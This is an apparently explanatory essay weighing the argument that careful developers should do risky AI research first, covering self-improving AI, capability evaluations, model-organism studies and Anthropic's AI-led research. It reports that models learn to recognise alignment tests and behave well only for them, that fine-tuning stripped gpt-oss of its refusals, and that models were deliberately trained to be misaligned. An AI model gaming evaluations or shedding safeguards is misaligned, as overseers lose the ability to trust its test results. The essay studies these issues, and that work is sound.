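# Should trusted developers do risky AI research first, so that rules can be set in advance?

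## The argument and its five premises

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune published a paper recommending a line of AI research that he considered more dangerous than the usual kind. In 2026 he explained why he had co-founded a company that pursues it. His reasons are one form of a wider argument about risky AI research, meaning research that could cause serious harm by accident, by theft, by spreading know-how or by speeding up dangerous progress. Roughly, the argument is that somebody will do this research, so it had better be somebody careful, and that if careful people get there early, society has time to set rules before everyone else catches up. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gives a version of this argument as a major reason it exists. Critics answer that careful developers speed up the danger, that they have declared themselves the trustworthy ones, and that the plan leaves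 a small number of people in control of very powerful systems.

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes training data. Training is expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights can run a full copy of the model fairly cheaply. A company can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its maker cannot practically take it back. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

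### Clune's reasons

Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) compares two main routes to general AI, by which he means roughly AI at least as smart as humans. Most researchers take what he calls the manual route, inventing components one at a time and counting on someone to eventually fit them together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a process that learns by itself how to produce general AI. It would search for good network designs, learning rules and training environments. As evidence that this can work, Clune points out that Darwinian evolution, a very simple process, produced the human mind. He thought this route was more likely to produce general AI first, and he wanted the field to shift a substantial part of its research investment towards it.

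Clune openly acknowledged the hazards of the approach, which aims to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to our own. Once somebody put the right ingredients together, an amount of computing power that had never before done much of interest might suddenly be enough, and the scientist who ran the experiment might find out only afterwards. He thought this unlikely to happen soon. Researchers would also have less control over the resulting AI's values than if they had built it piece by piece. If the process relied on competition for survival, as evolution does, it could breed violence and deception because those traits win. Clune noted that some organisations might use such competition anyway if they believed it was faster.

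Clune himself raised the question of why he should publish, and he gave three reasons. First, he thought technological advances do more good than harm on balance, though he conceded that this one could be the exception. Second, he thought society would be better off knowing about the route and its risks, because it could then prepare. Third, he found it hard to imagine society not taking the fastest path to general AI, and he could not easily think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. Some people he respected thought he should not publish, and he did so after debating it with them at length.

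By 2026 the idea was better known as recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer (2026) defines in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one still, and so on. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, says several start-ups are working on it and the major frontier companies also have it very much in mind. Clune's own company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). In July it signed a $410 million agreement to run its automated research system on Amazon's computers (Amazon, 2026).

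Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* restates the reasons but changes their form, now putting the benefits first and stating them strongly. He argues that AI far beyond human ability could cure all diseases, create abundance and supply what people need without wrecking ecosystems, and he thinks these gains outweigh the risks. He then says humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it as safe as possible. He adds that the technology can help make itself safer, and he and colleagues have built methods that automatically search frontier models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then patch.

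In 2019 the claim of inevitability was conditional (*if* this is the fastest path, society will surely take it), and it led to the conclusion that people should learn about the risks and start organising. By 2026 the claim has become unconditional, and the conclusion is now that careful people should build the technology.

Clune no longer lists the value of society knowing early among his reasons, but the idea still appears in his work with others. He collaborated on The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. In 2025 one of its papers passed human peer review for a conference workshop, and the team then withdrew it, as planned. Sakana AI, the company that led the project with university partners, wrote that responsible development includes telling the public that such papers are possible, and it urged scientists to agree on clear norms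 for handling them. The project applied the early-warning argument on a small scale by producing a troubling result under controlled conditions, disclosing it, and asking for rules.

### From one scientist to a company

Clune writes as a researcher deciding what to work on. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the same choice for anyone about to build an extremely powerful system. Hurrying might cause a global catastrophe, but waiting might only let someone less cautious build it first. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners.

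He divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes that at any time the cautious ones together have the power to contain the rest, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage. Having strong AI would probably help them do this. If cautious developers stay out of AI, the incautious ones will end up with the stronger systems, and the cautious ones won't be able to contain them.

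Meanwhile, the cautious developers look for a safe path through the minefield by doing technical research on making AI behave as intended. They also warn others where the mines are by measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems could be. In some cases they deliberately train a system to show a dangerous pattern of behaviour while keeping it too weak to do harm. Karnofsky thinks a good demonstration might persuade many developers to slow down. If the danger turned out to be low, cautious developers could move faster.

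He also sketches how warnings might turn into rules. People work out reasonable tests for whether an AI system is dangerous. The leading companies promise not to build or release a system that is dangerous by those tests, and newer companies come under pressure to promise the same. Eventually governments put similar principles into regulations and treaties and watch for projects that break them. He does not expect markets alone to bring this about, since much of it requires developers to do more than commercial incentives reward.

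Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a reason why the careful party doing the research should be a company. Its central claim is that much safety research has to be done on frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that, if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger. This research requires an institution that can build or obtain large models and that puts safety first.

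Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Its early practice was a compromise. It generally did not publish research that made AI more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The company also said that if safety turned out to be an essentially unsolvable problem, it would gather as much evidence of that as it could and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act to prevent dangerous AI.

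Askell and Carlsmith state the rationale much more briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Karnofsky contributed significantly to the document, which Business Today (2026) reported on in January 2026. It calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Commercial success is also part of the argument, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and a successful company has more influence over policy and industry norms. The careful developer therefore has to sell enough to stay near the frontier, whereas Clune's 2019 version only required a careful person to publish.

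In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the founders' aim as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. The company would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and so get its rivals to compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. In the same essay, he says that developers must now also slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

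### The five premises

Clune, Karnofsky and Anthropic lean on different parts of the argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The research will happen anyway.
2. Careful developers will do it with less harm.
3. Their results come early enough to become rules.
4. Outsiders can recognise such developers and hold them to account.
5. The cost of leaving the capability with them is acceptable.

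Premise 1 is a claim about what happens if careful developers abstain. It is also a claim about timing, since "anyway" could mean next year or in thirty years, and a long delay might be worth having. People who make the argument differ in how strongly they hold this premise. Clune says "inevitable", while Askell and Carlsmith say "if". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Amodei, in a later essay quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

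Premise 2 can hold even if a careful developer does some harm, as long as it does less than whoever would otherwise have done the work. If nobody else would have done it, the comparison is with no research at all, and all the harm the careful developer causes counts. That harm includes its effect on other developers as well as accidents in its own laboratory. Karnofsky points out that news of an impressive and powerful system can spur incautious developers to race harder and can show them what to aim for.

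Premise 3 concerns setting rules in advance, which means adopting standards or laws for a capability before it is widely available. The premise is that the careful developer's lead over everyone else lasts longer than institutions take to act once they have the results. It also assumes that the results reach rule-makers in a form they can use. In this spirit, Anthropic released internal data in *When AI builds itself* on how far AI already speeds up its own research, and warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

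Premise 4 is that there are known good actors, meaning developers whom others can identify as careful and can hold to account. A developer could be careful without outsiders being able to tell, or could have an excellent reputation and answer to no one. Clune states that his company is committed to putting safety first and to scaling up its efforts as the technology grows more powerful. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Karnofsky concedes that a developer can easily talk itself into believing that its own systems are safer than other people's. Part of the dispute is whether any existing developer is a known good actor in this sense.

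Premise 5 concerns a drawback of the plan. If careful developers publish everything, including model weights, careless developers get it too. Karnofsky therefore argues that careful developers must share some things widely, some selectively and some with nobody. They must keep the weights of a dangerous model to themselves and guard them against thieves, possibly including state hackers. If all goes well, a few organisations will have much stronger AI systems than anyone else can use. Someone who accepts the argument has to think the plan is worth this concentration of capability, at least until the rules are in place.

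The five premises don't include Clune's leading reason in 2026, that the benefits outweigh the risks, because that is a reason for someone to build the technology at some point. A person could agree with everything he writes about leukaemia and Alzheimer's and still prefer to wait twenty years, or to have a public body do the work. The benefits support particular developers going first only when combined with the premises above.

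### A modest version and a strong one

"Doing the research first" can mean two different things. The modest version of the argument supports studying a hazard in order to measure it. The standard tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. In 2023, Anthropic planned to go a little further by deliberately training traits such as deception into small models, too weak to be dangerous, to learn how the traits arise and how they change with scale. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

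The strong version is an argument for building the most capable systems first. In the announcement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, for example, Recursive Superintelligence describes self-improving AI as the fastest path to superintelligence, and it intends to take that path. A developer that follows the strong version creates the full hazard and relies on its own care to contain it.

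The two versions of the argument rely on the premises to different degrees. If a laboratory trains a small model to deceive and then studies it, who keeps the model matters little, and the work might be worth doing even if nobody else would ever have tried it. Its value depends almost entirely on whether the findings reach rule-makers in time. The case for a company building the world's strongest AI so that a careful developer is in the lead depends on all five premises.

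In practice, the modest version can turn into the strong one, and sometimes the two differ only in scale. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper Clune co-wrote on AI agents that improve themselves, the researchers say they are confident their experiments were never unsafe, "but scaled up versions of it could be". Anthropic's case for working at the frontier explicitly moves from the modest version to the strong one. If the worst problems appear only in the most capable models, researchers need access to such a model to measure them, and one way to ensure access is to build one.

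## Three kinds of risky AI research

Whether it makes sense for a careful developer to go first depends a lot on the kind of work. Testing a finished model for hacking skill and training a model that can design its own successor both count as risky AI research. After the test there is a new score, and after the training there is a new system. Sorting the research by what it adds to the world gives three kinds:

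- *Measurement* finds out what an existing model can do, without adding to its abilities. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong here.
- *Harmful-model research* deliberately gives a model a harmful trait in order to study it. The trait may be a skill, such as expertise in dangerous biology, or a tendency, such as deceiving users.
- *Capability research* builds systems that can do more than existing ones, including systems that improve themselves.

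These definitions depend on what the researchers make, not why they make it. The reason becomes important when a company builds a stronger model and says the purpose is safety.

### Measurement

Testers can't safely let somebody try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitute tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built. Biologists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that did not appear online. The model had to work out why a step had failed. Twelve experts answered questions from the same set for comparison. Most such questions are harmless in themselves, so the test is safe to run, but the score is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Being good at fixing failed experiments removes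 one obstacle to making a weapon, but others remain.

Measurement can still cause harm. A model taking a hacking test may reach real computers if the tester has set up the network badly, and a published set of test questions could teach readers something harmful. A subtler problem is that scores can mislead. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. A rule-maker could have mistaken that zero for inability, but when Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals away and added some training in biology, the model did better than the human experts.

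Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model can recognise them, because it could behave well just for the test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

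Strong models can also be too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete take a human. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

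An evaluation shows a rule-maker at least some of what a model can do, but testers might find more abilities with more coaxing. The result is enough to trigger a rule such as "any model that passes this test needs stronger safeguards", but it's a poor basis for declaring a model harmless. There is no obviously safer way to get the same information, although testers can isolate their computers and keep the most sensitive questions private.

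### Harmful-model research

The misleading zero is one reason OpenAI went further than measurement in 2025. It was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which would let attackers fine-tune the model, or train it further on new material. Testing only the planned release would have missed this risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore asked how dangerous the model could become in the hands of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To find out, they fine-tuned it themselves as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods.

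They first reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero, while keeping its general abilities intact. They then trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and separately in hacking.

In biology the scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more skilled. It still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared the model with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, that level means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better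 than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with web browsing.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. It improved the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model they tested scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up too early, which training in hacking did little to fix.

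OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field even after this fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The finding contributed to the decision to publish the model. OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned versions and described the method only in outline.

This is a good example of risky research informing a real decision while it could still be changed. But Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better. They also relied partly on a comparison with rival open-weight models, several of which were already about as capable in biology. This is a small-scale version of the premise that "it will happen anyway", which every developer can use in turn. Wallace and colleagues recognized that a series of releases, each barely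 more dangerous than the last, could bring open-weight models to the "High" level without any single release looking like a big step.

The findings also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, every model Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was well below "High" in hacking. Less than a year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a programme to secure important systems.

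OpenAI's study was about skills. Researchers also deliberately produce bad tendencies, usually in small models. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues created models with an effect that other researchers had reported a few months earlier. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed before the effect was first reported had not expected it.

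The earlier open-weight examples were hard to study because the standard one had 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and made no sense in about a third of its answers. Turner and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, then asked them open-ended questions on other topics and had another AI model grade the answers. Their best models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and made sense 99% of the time. The effect appeared in three families of models, and in one model with only half a billion parameters. Turner and colleagues published the misaligned models so that other groups could look for the cause.

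They could do this with little risk because a model that small can't do much. OpenAI was right to be more careful with a fine-tuned version of a far stronger model, since a thief would have got the finished result of expensive work. Even so, a misaligned model on a laboratory's computers is much easier to contain than an altered virus from gain-of-function research.

Both studies show rule-makers that a safety test is no longer valid once somebody retrains the model. Turner and colleagues add that a developer could cause broad misbehaviour without intending it. Neither study can establish how often such traits arise by themselves in ordinary training, because researchers who put a trait in on purpose learn only that it can arise and what it looks like.

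For research on bad tendencies, using the smallest model that shows the effect is already the safer way to get results, as long as the effect works similarly in large models. Testing a small substitute would not have answered OpenAI's question, because the question was about gpt-oss itself. But OpenAI only had to ask that question because it wanted to publish the weights.

### Capability research

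Capability research creates the hazard at full scale. A familiar danger is that stronger models are more useful to thieves and other criminals. Self-improvement adds another danger, which Anthropic warns about: the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is not neutral, because the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement.

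At a workshop in July 2025, some experts saw this as a path to rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI*. There was little data from inside the companies at the time, but now there is some.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for the company's own work. Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). The scale used to rate AI's involvement comes from Epoch AI, an independent research group. "Leading" means making the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*,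 2026). AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000 in a month.

However, Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding up the company's progress. To study the speed of progress, METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, and it found no bottleneck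 holding progress back. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

The doubling is a rough estimate. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Still, this is much better evidence than there was in the spring. In March, the median guess among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI had multiplied their output by four, and Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

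The strongest doubt concerns the phrase "well-specified tasks". AI does best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with company data on real work. Naam calculates that the forecasts overstate the length of task AI can reliably complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

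Naam's objection applies mainly to forecasts of what AI will soon do alone, and less to the claim that AI has already sped up the people who use it. Even the low estimate, a 1.4-fold speedup, would mean that progress which used to take seven months now takes five. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down later.

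### Why measuring self-improvement is hard to separate from pursuing it

Rule-makers can get some of these measurements without the acceleration. For biological weapons, nobody has to make a pathogen to get a test score. Some parts of AI research can be tested in a similar way. Anthropic gives each new model a small, self-contained exercise in which it tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

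The most important measurement is how much faster a whole company improves its models when AI does the work, and observers can only measure this at a company that is letting AI do it. Anthropic let Claude lead 26% of its research in August. If it had kept Claude's share at 1%, it would have had much less evidence to report, but also much less risk to warn about.

A good test of research skill can also be used to train models in that skill. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. An automatic way to score research ability may well make it possible to train that ability too.

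Sharing the evidence is also a problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and if it is, the best evidence about self-improvement also partly shows developers how to achieve it. Rule-makers received METR's conclusions but had to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

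They also received them late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

A safer alternative is to measure what goes into the research. Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs, and a developer can report how it divides that power without handing any more research to AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies could set themselves limits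 based on it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks to this, including that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in how much AI research they can do.

### A stronger model for safety research

A company might train a model stronger than any before it and say that it needs the model for safety research. By the definitions above, this is capability research, because it produces a more capable system. The purpose might justify the work, but it doesn't change the category. If it did, companies could reclassify almost any training run, since safety researchers can find some use for nearly any stronger model.

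The company's claim may be sincere, and some evidence supports it. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

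The failure to transfer supports the company's case, because it suggests that some safety research does need large models. The success supports it less than it may seem to, because the agents ran on existing models. The experiment is therefore a reason to use strong models for safety research before training stronger ones.

OpenAI makes a similar claim for automated research in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it now has a system that can do the work of a research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a researcher could also work on safety. But it adds that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choices.

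Outsiders can test the company's claim by looking at how it uses its resources. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed as capability work anything that served safety and capability equally. But even if the true overall share were three times as high, more than four fifths of the research computing would have gone elsewhere. With these figures, a company can fairly say that its models are useful for safety research, but not that this is their main purpose.

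What happens to the model afterwards also matters. A company that needed a model only for a study could keep it on isolated computers and delete it at the end. Anthropic's first Claude, by contrast, went from safety research to public release.

### How far the modest argument reaches

The modest version of the argument works well for measurement and for most harmful-model research, because researchers can give rule-makers the result and lock up or destroy whatever is dangerous. OpenAI could delete its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and would still know what it learned from them. Turner and colleagues could have kept their misaligned models private and still shown that the effect exists.

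A developer that builds a stronger system usually wants to keep it, either to sell it or to speed up its own work. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about release, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason they gave was competitive advantage. If companies do keep these models internal, the full hazard will exist while rule-makers know about it mostly from what the developer chooses to report.

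The work is also easier to check in the modest cases. Anyone with fairly ordinary equipment can repeat an experiment on a model with half a billion parameters, so nobody has to trust that the researchers were careful or honest. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, other laboratories could try to make it more dangerous than OpenAI had managed to. But no outside group can repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic without Anthropic's permission.

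The argument for building a stronger model also assumes that somebody else would have built it anyway, an assumption that isn't needed to justify testing an existing model.

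## Whether the research would happen anyway

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate and no job. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

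Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever leads to the most well-being overall. In the selection in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, he says a utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. Williams doubted that it was right, let alone obvious. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that utilitarians leave this out.

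Williams's story is about as favourable to George's excuse as it could be. There is one post, somebody is sure to take it, and that person is keener than George. Williams could stipulate all this, but a real developer has to show it. If it's all true, less weapons research gets done with George in the job, and it is hard to say how his accepting makes the world worse. Yet many people still feel that he would bear some blame. Being replaceable is therefore not a complete excuse, even for somebody who really is replaceable.

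AI developers are mostly less replaceable than George. He takes a post that already exists, but someone who founds an AI company creates new posts while rival laboratories carry on with theirs. George also does good mainly by working slowly, whereas Anthropic says a careful developer has to stay near the frontier, which means working about as fast as the companies it hopes to improve on. Any good it does must then come from working more safely or from what it tells everyone else.

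Williams also thought George's choice wouldn't influence other people, because his situation isn't public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. That is a fair assumption about an unemployed chemist, but not about a company whose decisions investors, rivals and governments follow closely.

### Glover on making no difference

Two years after Williams, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). One of his main examples is a scientist who works on chemical weapons and correctly says that somebody else would do the work if he didn't. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he has to take this excuse seriously. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he thinks an act isn't wrong if it truly makes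 no difference, but that many acts only seem to make no difference.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later, feeling some guilt, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, each of which holds a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice. He contrasts this with an election, where a single vote changes nothing unless the result is extremely close.

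Whether anybody ever builds a self-improving system may be like the election, because if ten groups can do it, taking one away might change nothing. The timing is more like the beans. Suppose twelve companies together bring the date forward by a year. Each can say that its own contribution hardly matters, but by Glover's reasoning each is responsible for about a month. A developer can therefore be right that the research will happen anyway but wrong that its own work makes no difference.

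Glover also tells the weapons scientist to consider side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research instead. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what colleagues regard as acceptable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work. A scientist who takes the job for subtle reasons can campaign too, but people will suspect hypocrisy. Anthropic has this problem when it warns about self-improvement while Claude leads a quarter of its research. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, when people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people abandon it.

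These effects don't always decide the matter. Glover allows that taking the job could be right for an obscure scientist with a large family, no other offers and perhaps little influence on anyone. A refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Most people who say "it will happen anyway" about AI are closer to Russell in influence. Amodei runs a leading company, and Clune's 2019 paper was an explicit attempt to change what the field worked on.

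Glover and Williams disagree about cases where abstaining would change nothing. Glover criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, roughly that evil may enter the world but not through me. He thinks a person who follows it may be protecting their own moral purity in a way that leaves other people worse off. Evidence about AI will not settle that disagreement, but both philosophers need to know whether the careful person takes somebody else's place, which is partly a factual question.

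### Substitution and addition

Careful research may replace careless research or merely add to it. The difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether trusted developers should go first, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A careful project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless one has a 6% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the careless project goes ahead. When the careful project would take the careless one's place, as in George's situation, going first is clearly better because it cuts the risk from 6% to 2%.

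Now suppose that both projects happen. The careful one has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster and the careless one has a 94% chance. If an accident in one doesn't affect the chance of an accident in the other, the chance that both avoid disaster is 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.9212, which leaves about a 7.9% chance of at least one disaster. The risk from the careless project alone would have been 6%, so the careful developer has made the world more dangerous even though it was as careful as it promised to be.

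A defender of going first can answer that early results lead to rules, which make the careless project safer. How much safer? Call the careless project's new risk *r*. Going first breaks even when the chance of avoiding every disaster is back at 94%:

0.98 × (1 − *r*) = 0.94

This gives an *r* of about 4.1%. The rules have to cut the careless project's risk by roughly a third to cancel the risk that the careful project added, so going first is worthwhile only if they cut it by more.

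| What happens | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| The careless project alone | 6% |
| The careful project alone | 2% |
| Both, with no useful rules | 7.9% |
| Both, with rules that cut the careless project's risk to 4.1% | 6% |

The answer depends heavily on the careful project's own risk. If that risk were 4% instead of 2%, the rules would have to cut the careless project's risk by about two thirds, to below 2.1%.

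The more careless projects there are, the smaller the cut in each one's risk needed to offset the risk the careful project adds. With three careless projects at 6% each, the total risk is about 17% without the careful project and about 19% with it. Rules would apply to all three, so cutting each one's risk from 6% to just under 5.4% would offset the increase. When there are many careless projects, a careful developer is less likely to replace any of them, but a rule that works reduces the total risk by much more.

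Premise 1 also doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the careful project would reliably replace the careless one, but the careless one has only a 50% chance of happening if the careful developer stays out. Staying out then carries a 3% risk and going first carries 2%, so going first is still safer. It becomes the riskier choice once the careless project's chance of happening falls below one in three. This reasoning applies only when the careful project replaces the careless one. If it replaces nobody and produces no useful rules, it adds risk even if the careless project was inevitable.

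The calculation treats one disaster and two as equally bad, and it ignores how soon they happen. It also assumes the projects' risks are independent. If both projects used the same flawed method, their accidents would tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 7.9%, though never below 6%. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the careful project influences the careless one only through rules. If news of the careful project also made the careless one hurry, as Karnofsky feared, and raised its risk to 7%, the rules would have to reduce that risk to 4.1%, a cut of more than 40%.

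### When care depends on the race

The example gives the careful project a fixed 2% risk, but a developer in a race may have to choose between being careful and being first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that choice.

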